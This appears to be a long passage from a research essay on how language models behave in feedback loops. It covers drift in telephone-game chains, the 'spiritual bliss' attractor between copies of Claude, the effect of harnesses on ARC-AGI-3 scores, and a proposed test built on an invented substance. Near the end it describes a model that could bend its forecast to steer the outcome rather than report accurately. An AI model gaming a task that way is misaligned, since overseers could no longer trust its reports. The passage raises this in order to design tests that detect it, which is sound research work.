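Text can also drift without any reward. In the children's game of telephone, each player whispers a message to the next, and the last version often has little in common with the first. Perez, Kovač and colleagues had language models play this game for 50 steps in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024). At each step, a fresh copy of the model received only the previous copy's text and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. With six models, three instructions, 20 starting texts and five repeats, there were 1,800 chains.

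They measured four properties of every text: its toxicity, its positivity, its length, and its difficulty, measured in years of schooling. Toxicity changed fastest and soon fell to nearly zero. Positivity changed little when the models only rephrased the texts. On average, GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B shortened the texts, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral lengthened them. Difficulty barely changed in the first step but changed dramatically over the whole chain.

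Toxicity fell in these chains but rises in the Twitter example. A chain has no readers whose reactions favour provocative text, so the models' own tendencies determine the direction. Predicting the drift requires considering what the loop rewards as well as the model.

To find out whether different starts ended alike, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line to each property:

value after 50 steps = I + s × value at the start.

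Suppose texts that start at −0.5 on the scale from negative to positive end at 0.2, and those that start at 0.5 end at 0.4. The line through these points has slope s = 0.2 and intercept I = 0.3. Applying this line repeatedly leads to the fixed point I/(1 − s), here 0.375. The researchers call this point an attractor, a state towards which different starts converge, and define its strength as 1 − |s|, here 0.8. If s were 1, the starting differences would persist and the strength would be zero. The bank-run function f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p has the same form, with a strength of 0.2.

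All 72 combinations of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition. The definition was easy to meet, because the starting texts already covered a wide range and the scale had fixed ends, so the final texts could hardly spread out much further. The differences in strength are more informative. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, and toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties.

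A straight line can also have only one fixed point. With both Llama3 models, the texts ended up in two groups, one more positive than the other, so the fitted attractor may lie between them, where few texts end. For those models, the group a text ended up in still depended on where it started or on chance.

A one-round test can lead someone to choose the more toxic model for a long chain. When the models in these chains took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but Llama3-8B's was much less toxic after nine.

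Perez and colleagues also tested the base versions of two models. These drifted towards attractors too, so post-training isn't necessary for drift. Post-training did shift the drift towards shorter and more difficult texts, and it appeared to strengthen the pull towards low toxicity.

### Meaning and certainty

A text can keep its tone and length while its facts change. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) repeatedly translated English texts into other languages, such as French and Thai, and back. It compared each new English version with the original and found that small changes in wording, meaning and fact accumulated. Adding languages or models often made this worse. Making the sampling less random and the prompts stricter reduced the distortion but didn't remove it.

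*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studied changes in how certain a text sounds, such as when a finding that a drug "may" help becomes a statement that it does. Models repeatedly rewrote their own previous versions. Some changes in certainty levelled off, while others kept growing in the same direction. Lowering the temperature had reduced other kinds of distortion in earlier work, but it didn't eliminate this one.

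When a text is repeatedly paraphrased or translated, each model in the chain sees the latest version but not the original, so it can't tell how far the text has already moved from it. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) treats such chains as an approximation of how text passes between many users, who would rarely have the original either. If every model were also shown the original and compared it with the latest version, the chain would become a loop with negative feedback.

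Something similar works in conversations. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B had to respect fixed limits while a user kept making conflicting requests. It exceeded the word limit in the second and third turns, but complied again in the fourth after a reminder of the original rules. GPT-4.1 followed the rules throughout without help.

### Copies of a model talking to each other

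Conversations between models can also drift, even though keeping the earlier turns in context should make them easier to keep on topic than a chain. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic, 2025) describes tests in which two copies of Opus 4 could talk about anything. In 90 to 100 per cent of conversations, they quickly turned to consciousness and their own existence. They went on to thank each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had moved to themes of cosmic unity, with Sanskrit phrases, emoji or blank messages. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared 96 times per conversation on average, and one conversation contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times.

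Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and says it emerged without intentional training. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the person who ran the experiments recalls being startled that basically all the conversations followed the same path.

These conversations all began in much the same way, though, because every prompt offered complete freedom in slightly different words. Automated safety tests, which gave the model a specific task or role, are a harder test of whether conversations that start differently end in the same state. Opus 4 reached that state within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of these tests, including some that began with harmful requests. The effect therefore also occurred outside free conversation, but much less often.

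The length of the loop also mattered. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed philosophy and expressed gratitude but had not started sending blank messages, so a seven-turn test would not have revealed that behavior.

In 2026, Anthropic repeated the experiment for its system card on Claude Mythos Preview, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models.

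| Model | Most common topic | How conversations ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Bliss state, 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance | Single emoji, 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience | Circular talk about being unable to stop, 55% |

The bliss state disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards, but the newer models still got stuck. In some conversations, the copies invented a small task at the start and abandoned it within a few turns. Newer training seems to have changed where conversations end up more than it changed the models' tendency to drift when they have nothing to work on.

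One possible explanation, from Ko and Geiping's *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone, and these small increases add up. They credit the idea to Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, which compares the conversations to an AI repeatedly copying a picture, where a slight bias can end in caricature. Such positive feedback would explain why the tone escalates, but not why the newer models settle on emoji or endless goodbyes.

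### Whether the ending belongs to the model

The Alignment Forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes 30-turn conversations between copies of the same model, using models from several developers and five openings. GPT-5.2 designed systems and procedures, while Grok's conversations became word salad. When GPT-5.2 was told to talk about climbing, it began with ordinary questions and ended by repeating "Grades are local". These descriptions are based on reading a handful of conversations, and the five openings were near-paraphrases of one another.

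The same post follows Olmo, an open model, through its post-training. After 6,000 steps of training on example answers, every conversation became an exact repetition of polite phrases. Training on pairs of better and worse answers produced more variety. The conversations were richest early in reinforcement learning, but by step 2,300 four of the five had turned into meditative phrases such as "I wait." So the way conversations end can change several times during post-training, while the pre-training data stay the same.

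Ko and Geiping used more varied starting points. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one side for and the other against, and converted every message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then subtracted the topic's average from each message's numbers, to compare how the models talked rather than what they talked about. When models debated copies of themselves, different models' debates had similar numbers at first and then diverged.

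Their main score for this separation is weaker evidence than it looks. It takes the average squared distance between one model's final messages and those of its nearest neighbour, then divides it by the spread of the first model's messages. They treat any value above one as separation. But the distance includes the spread of both groups, so two equally varied models that ended in the same place would score 2. Gemini Flash scored 4.08, and the other seven models scored between 1.50 and 2.39. Better evidence is that repeated runs ended in similar regions and that debates without assigned sides also moved apart.

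Claude Haiku 4.5 provides the best evidence that how a conversation ends depends on the model. Two research groups started its conversations in very different ways, and both found that it tended to comment on the conversation itself. In the debates, it did this far more than any other model. In Anthropic's free conversations, half of its exchanges were mainly about the conversation.

Haiku also drew other models towards its style. Ko and Geiping compared where a model ended up after talking with a different model to where each of the two ended up after talking with a copy of itself. On a scale from 0 (the model's own endpoint with a copy) to 1 (its partner's), Haiku moved to 0.27 on average and GPT-4.1 nano to 0.67. The models moved even further, by about 0.7 to 0.9 of the distance between those endpoints, in directions off the line connecting them, so a mixed conversation isn't simply an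 average of the two models.

The models' opinions didn't always change as their style did. Without assigned sides, the models settled at their own levels of support for a topic instead of becoming steadily more extreme. Some conversations also never got stuck repeating. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), pairs of models began repeating each other's messages within 25 turns from 35 of 50 opening sentences, sometimes early and sometimes only near the end.

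### Do models see the drift coming?

All these experiments measured what the models did. To test reasoning about the loop, researchers would have to ask a model to predict where the conversation or chain will end up, and then run it. No one seems to have published such a test, although several results come close.

Anthropic later explained the experiment to Claude Opus 4 and showed it the transcripts. The model expressed surprise but claimed to recognise much of the content. Its surprise hints that it would not have predicted the bliss state, but those conversations usually had an amazed tone too, so the reaction may reflect style more than a mistaken expectation.

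Models sometimes notice the drift but continue anyway. In one conversation from the Alignment Forum post, Claude Sonnet and Grok invented a colour and a ritual to honour it. Claude then wrote that they were repeating their own outputs and should perhaps stop. Grok agreed, but they continued with ever shorter messages. Claude Mythos Preview likewise described the loop without acting on the description in its conversations about being unable to end the conversation.

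*Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes more direct evidence on foresight from GovSim, a 2024 simulation that tests whether agents can cooperate sustainably. Most models failed, which the survey attributes to their not understanding the long-term effects of their actions on the group. More of them succeeded when prompted to consider what would happen if everybody did the same, so they apparently could work out some of the consequences but didn't do so unprompted. This result may not apply to models newer than 2024, or to a model predicting the effects of its own next fifty messages rather than of everybody's actions.

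Training a model to predict its own behaviour, as in the self-prediction experiments described earlier, can also change that behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) trained models to predict how readily they agree with statements. The models got much better at it, but the training also changed how readily they agreed. A forecast that matched the old behaviour could therefore be wrong about the new behaviour. The training data has to describe the model that the training produces, which is another fixed-point problem.

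A direct test could use Anthropic's set-up and have a model read the opening prompt, learn that it will talk to a copy of itself for 30 turns, and give a probability for each of several topics and endings. The researchers would then run 200 conversations without showing the forecast to either copy. Since the forecast couldn't influence the result, an ordinary scoring rule such as the Brier loss would reward honest forecasts. The same model should also forecast its first reply, to separate poor self-knowledge from a failure to work out how small changes add up.

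The model's score would mean little without comparisons. One is a forecast that the conversation stays as it began. Another is a forecast by a different model with the same information, since general knowledge about chatbots might be enough to predict the outcome. The bliss state is now famous, so a Claude model could predict it from memory and be wrong about its own behavior. The equivalent question for the Twitter agent is how toxic its posts will be after one, ten and fifty rounds.

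A second set of conversations, in which both copies read the forecast before starting, would test whether foreseeing the drift helps a model avoid it. One conversation in the Alignment Forum post gives some reason to doubt that it does. Its prompt told GPT-5.2 to talk like a person and not to design frameworks, procedures or decision trees. The copies began by discussing the feeling that busy days all seem alike, but by the twenty-second turn they had built a branching system for choosing a ten-minute task.

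## Testing with loops a model cannot have seen

A model that handles a feedback loop well may have reasoned about how the loop behaves or recalled it from training. Testing the model on a loop that appears nowhere in its training data would help distinguish the two. But developers of commercial models rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders can't search it. Even a complete search for the exact problem wouldn't be enough, because a model can also learn the answer from a translation or the method from many similar problems.

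The ARC Prize Foundation publishes tests made of puzzles on coloured grids and keeps the puzzles for official scores private. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes running an earlier version of the test on Google's Gemini 3, with a prompt that mentioned neither the test's name nor which number stood for which colour. In its reasoning, the model still matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as the test does. Gemini 3 had evidently seen this type of puzzle before, even if the private puzzles were new to it. The foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained their models on so many similar puzzles that the private ones required much less reasoning.

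### What can be new about a loop

A test can replace the water tank with a vat of some invented substance, as in the system-dynamics tests with gibberish nouns. The new wording makes the problem harder to recognise, but a model that still recognises it can use what it has read about tanks. New numbers, such as k = 1.17 instead of 1.2, prevent the model from copying a printed table, but it can still follow a printed method.

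A new rule, such as a valve that adds water when the gauge reads too high, makes the remembered answer wrong. A test with such a rule is more informative because recall and reasoning lead to different answers.

The structure of the loop can also be new. For example, swapping the gauges of two tanks makes each valve respond to the other tank's level. The stability condition for a single tank no longer applies, so the model has to work out the behaviour from the links. This novelty is the hardest to establish, because the same structure may appear in a textbook on another subject. Asking a model whether it recognises the problem, as in the market experiments, detects only memories the model can report.

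### Changing a familiar rule

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) tested language models on altered versions of familiar tasks. According to Han and colleagues, models had to write Python code as if the language numbered the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. Many wrote code for ordinary Python despite the instructions, which is fairly clear evidence of recall. A correct answer would be harder to interpret, because R and MATLAB do count from 1 and a model could have learned this from them.

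NewtonBench, by Zheng and colleagues, applies the idea to physics. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), it contains 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. Each task changes a real law while keeping its units consistent, and the model has to discover the changed law through experiments. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) uses another language model to judge whether the submitted law is mathematically equivalent to the hidden one, ignoring the values of constants. It also measures the error of the submitted law's predictions on 5,000 inputs.

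A test of feedback needs to score a model on both the law and its prediction of how the system behaves. Whether the water level settles in the tank with the delayed gauge depends on the constant k, so a model could get the law right and still be wrong about what happens to the water.

A model may score low on a task with an altered rule because the task is hard even with the real rule. *SciGame* (2026) therefore pairs real laws with altered ones to test whether a model follows the evidence when it contradicts a familiar law. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes a room with ordinary physics as a control and changes one law in each of its 14 other basic scenes.

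A model may also fail because it chose uninformative experiments. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) gives it a fixed number of experiments, then requires an explanation in words and a program that implements the law. In another version, the model proposes laws from the results of experiments it didn't choose, so the difference between the two scores measures the effect of its choices. These tests end once the model submits a law, so they don't show whether it could use the law to control a system.

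### Languages drawn at random

Changing a familiar rule leaves most of the original problem in place. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) instead uses whole problems drawn at random. Each problem comes from an imaginary machine with three states, each marked 0 or 1. The letters a, b and c move the machine from state to state. The model sees 30 letters with the marks for the first 29 and has to give the last mark.

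In one such machine, the letters a, b and c stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the mark is 1 whenever their running total is divisible by 3. The letters a, b, c, b produce the marks 1, 0, 1, 0. Like a tank's, the machine's state depends on everything that came before. But the model's answers don't affect that state, so the task has no feedback loop.

Gupta and colleagues compared the models with a simple rule that finds earlier occurrences of the sequence's last few symbols and predicts whatever usually followed them. They also wrote a program that tries every three-state machine and takes a vote among those that fit.

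| Forecaster | Examples only | Structure explained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 96.7% |
| o3-mini | 74.7% | 92.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.9% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o | 83.7% | 82.6% |
| Rule using the last five symbols | 93.5% | – |
| Trying every machine | 96.4% | – |

None of the models did as well as the simple rule when given only examples. When the prompt explained that a three-state machine had produced the marks, GPT-5 matched the exhaustive program. Evidently it could do the calculation but had not worked out what kind of process produced the marks. The explanation helped less in a second task, which was to complete a string so that the machine accepts it. GPT-5's score rose from 77.9 to 87.5 per cent, still below the simple rule's 91.7 per cent.

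The exhaustive program missed 3.6 per cent of the marks because 29 examples don't always determine the next one, so 100 per cent would have been the wrong standard for judging the models.

Gupta and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers for the machine that adds modulo 3. The model never worked out that the machine was adding, but it often learned that the letter a leaves the mark unchanged and that b or c turns a 1 into a 0. These two correct rules settle five-ninths of the cases. The model was right 93.5 per cent of the time in those cases and 43.8 per cent in the rest, a difference its average score does not show.

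There are only 78,786 three-state machines, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge they can't guarantee that their languages were absent from the training data. Larger machines would solve this, because there are too many of them for any corpus to contain most. The results in the table mostly come from 30 languages per model, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Researchers could also generate feedback loops at random. Five quantities have twenty possible arrows between them. If each arrow can be absent, or else positive or negative with a delay of zero to three steps, there are 9²⁰ possible diagrams, or about 10¹⁹. No corpus could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Somebody would still have to sort through the generated diagrams, because many would work like familiar loops or run out of control whatever the operator did.

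### Exploring a world before the test

People usually learn about a loop by trying things out, often before they know how they will use what they learn. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents WorldTest, a method that tests this kind of learning. The player first explores a small world without a goal or reward and can start over at any time. The player then faces a task whose answer depends on how the world works.

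AutumnBench is their set of 43 such worlds, all coloured grids, some of which simulate plant growth or sandcastles. Each world comes with three tasks: choosing the missing part of a picture from six options, noticing when a rule has changed, and reaching a target layout without starting over. The second task is closest to what an operator in a feedback loop needs to do, such as noticing that a supplier has become slower.

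People outperformed all five models, which included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, on every type of task, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Warrier and colleagues used the 80th percentile of twenty people's scores on each problem to represent an engaged person, and gave each model only one attempt. A model would also have looked stronger if they had run it twenty times and reported one of its better results.

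People restarted at least once in every world, while Claude never restarted in 31 of the 43. After a restart, people were more likely than the models to repeat much of what they had done before, which makes it easier to see the effect of a single change.

Warrier and colleagues also report that waiting and restarting made up a quarter of people's distinct actions and less than 7 per cent of the models'. This is weaker evidence, because people's screens recorded a wait automatically whenever they did nothing, and clicking on many different cells lowers a model's share even if it waits just as often. Waiting would still matter in a loop with a delay, because a player who always acts again before the first effect arrives can't easily tell which action caused it.

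Some models detected during the test that the test data contradicted a rule they had learned, but still applied the rule. None of the five models is current, so these results are mainly useful for deciding what to test for.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, drops the separate exploration phase. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The model is prompted to win the game but isn't told the controls, the rules or what counts as winning. Every game has several levels, and in later ones the player has to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

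The foundation made 25 games public and kept 110 private, 55 of them for testing commercial models. It considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate programs. The private games contain many mechanics that the public ones don't.

The foundation scores a level by dividing the human baseline number of actions by the model's and squaring the result. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent, and the foundation stops any model that reaches five times the baseline. A low score can therefore mean that the model found the solution slowly or never found it. When the foundation says that humans can solve all the games, it means that at least two of ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average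 tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

At release, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50 per cent. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness. The harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves to the game.

### What the harness lets the model remember

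ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context-management features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. The table shows Astra's scores on the private games at different reasoning settings.

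| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Each figure is a single score without a spread, so the small differences among the adapter scores mean little, but the gap between the adapter and the Standard harness is far too large to dismiss for that reason.

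OpenAI had already found the cause in July, when it examined GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from scratch. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI benefits if people accept this explanation, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support it.

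A harness determines which of a model's outputs return to it as input, so the harness is part of the feedback loop that the test measures. Comparisons between models must therefore use the same harness. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness.

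Some harnesses also supply strategies. In an early trial, researchers built harnesses around three public games. One raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of another game from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but the score on yet another game stayed at zero. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general settings available to every customer but rejects harnesses made for the benchmark.

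*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the newest result, a score of 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra with a provider adapter. It also reports that Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent. The article appeared on a small news site and needs confirmation.

### What these scores show about feedback

Every move in ARC-AGI-3 changes what the model sees next, so Astra's result is strong evidence that a current model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar closed loop from the effects of its own actions. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, which blind trial and error can't explain.

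It's less certain how new this kind of loop was to the model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public and could have trained it on similar games. The article reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In one game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games but can't tell what data Anthropic used. Astra came out even later, so its training may also have included such games, in which case they would be missing only from its pre-training.

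The very low scores at release were also misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40 per cent on the private games, but in *DiG-bench* (2026) it completed every level of five text games that imitate public ARC-AGI-3 games. The text versions may have been easier, since the researchers couldn't reproduce all the spatial puzzles, but the model could clearly discover some hidden rules.

The scores also don't distinguish between kinds of feedback. ARC Prize cautions that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals". Unlike a warehouse, the games wait while the model thinks, and many let it undo a move. They also don't include people who react to the model's forecasts, for example by withdrawing money. The published scores don't show whether games with delayed effects are harder, so a model could score 99.9 per cent and still fail to account for beer it has ordered but not yet received.

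### A complete test on one invented loop

Testing those abilities separately requires a loop whose sign and delay the researchers can change. Suppose a vat contains murn, an invented substance, and the operator wants to keep the level at 50. Any distance from 50 grows by a fifth each round. The operator sets a dial, and the murn rises or falls by that amount. With y for the distance from 50 and u for the dial setting, the rule is

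y(t+1) = 1.2·y(t) + u(t).

Leaving the dial alone makes things worse, so a model can't succeed by doing nothing. In the reversed version, the plus before u becomes a minus. In the delayed version, u(t−2) replaces u(t), so the dial takes effect two rounds later.

The model first describes the loop by stating what affects the level, in which direction and when, and what happens if nobody touches the dial. The researchers can score this description one causal link at a time against an answer key.

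Next, the model predicts the level with its own actions fixed in advance. If the murn starts at 60 and the dial is set to −10 for one round and to zero afterwards, the correct levels are as follows.

| Round | Original | Reversed dial | Delayed dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 52.0 | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| 2 | 52.4 | 76.4 | 64.4 |
| 3 | 52.9 | 81.7 | 57.3 |
| 4 | 53.5 | 88.0 | 58.7 |

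The three sequences differ so much that a wrong answer often reveals its cause. A model that gives 52.0 for the reversed dial has ignored the reversal.

Finally, the model operates the dial itself for perhaps thirty rounds, and its score is the average distance from 50. The original version is too easy to reveal much. An operator who always sets the dial to 50 minus the current level brings the level from 60 to 52 and then to 50.4, but the same rule fails when the delay is added.

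| Round | Dial at −1 times the distance | Dial at −0.4 times the distance | Counting settings under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| 2 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| 3 | 57.3 | 63.3 | 50 |
| 4 | 46.7 | 61.1 | 50 |
| 5 | 31.7 | 57.6 | 50 |
| 6 | 20.7 | 53.8 | 50 |
| 7 | 18.2 | 50.1 | 50 |
| 8 | 30.1 | 47.1 | 50 |

The operator in the last column calculates where the level will be when the dial takes effect. It sets the dial to −17.28 once and then leaves it at zero. The strong rule in the first column keeps overshooting, and by round 11 the level is about 116.

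If the dial is set to −k times the distance, the level settles for any k between 0.2 and 2.2 without the delay, but only between 0.2 and about 0.57 with it. For an ordinary tank with the same delay, k must be between 0 and about 0.62. A model that recommends 0.6 or 0.1 may therefore have reproduced the tank's condition from its training data without accounting for the fact that murn grows by itself.

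### Comparisons and repeated runs

The same equation can describe a leaning pole whose tilt grows by a fifth each round unless somebody pushes it back. Pre-training data surely includes a great deal about balancing poles and nothing about murn, which is invented. Giving a model both problems with identical numbers shows how much the familiar setting helps. The pole's controls can also be reversed, to measure how much familiarity hurts the model's performance when the usual response is wrong.

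The researchers should run every version with the rule stated and with the rule hidden. *DiG-bench* makes this comparison with its games. In the hidden version, the model would get some free rounds for experiments. In another group of runs, it would instead get a log of somebody else's experiments, as a check on the model's own choices. The settings in this log should be random. Otherwise they could reveal the rule, just as the expert's choice of box revealed the prize.

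The two fixed rules in the table provide a baseline, and a simulator that plans ahead gives the best achievable score. People should play too, with the same text, the same number of rounds and a reward for doing well. The researchers should report every score, because a few groups with extreme results can dominate the average, as they did in the Beer Game.

Researchers should vary the growth rate, target and starting level between runs, and repeat some runs with the same numbers to separate the model's own randomness from the difficulty of the problem. If half of the runs succeed, the standard error is about nine percentage points with 30 runs and five with 100. The results should list the worst runs separately, since a loop can turn a small slip into a large deviation. Warrier and colleagues also recommend testing several wordings of the prompt and reporting how much the results vary. Researchers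 should test the model with and without its earlier reasoning in the context, and report whether it could run code, since a few lines of code are enough to predict the murn.

### What the patterns would mean

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Good with the pole, poor with murn | Recall |
| Treats the reversed pole as an ordinary one, but handles the reversed murn correctly | Recall |
| Correct description, wrong levels for fixed settings | Failure to predict |
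| Correct levels for any settings it is given, poor choice of its own | Failure to act |
| Good when the rule is stated, poor when it is hidden | Failure to learn the rule |
| Wrong predictions, but a steady level | A simple rule that suits this loop |

Poor control can come from a failure to predict or a failure to act, so the model should also forecast the result of each setting before using it. If it predicts the overshoot and chooses the setting anyway, it has failed to act on what it worked out, as Gemma2 did with the levers. If it predicts that the level will settle, the forecast was the problem. The researchers can confirm this by giving the model the simulator's forecasts for several plans. If it then picks a good plan, it can act well when it doesn't have to predict.

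A model that does well with both stories may have recognised the equation instead of reasoning from scratch. Recognition is less likely if the loops are drawn at random and have several stocks and delays. A model that also does well on those has probably learned a general method, and it matters little whether that method came from a textbook.

In the last version, which has no dial, the model's own output affects the level. The model publishes a forecast of the next level, and a crew removes murn equal to half the difference if the forecast is above 50, or adds that amount if it is below. If the level is 60, it would rise to 62 without the crew.

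| Forecast | Crew's action | Next level |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | Removes 6 | 56 |
| 58 | Removes 4 | 58 |
| 74 | Removes 12 | 50 |

The only forecast that comes true is 58. A model that forecasts 62 has ignored the effect of its own forecast. A forecast of 74 brings the murn exactly to the target but is wrong by 24, so the instructions must make clear that the model's task is to forecast accurately. If a model still answers 74, it is using its forecast to control the vat.
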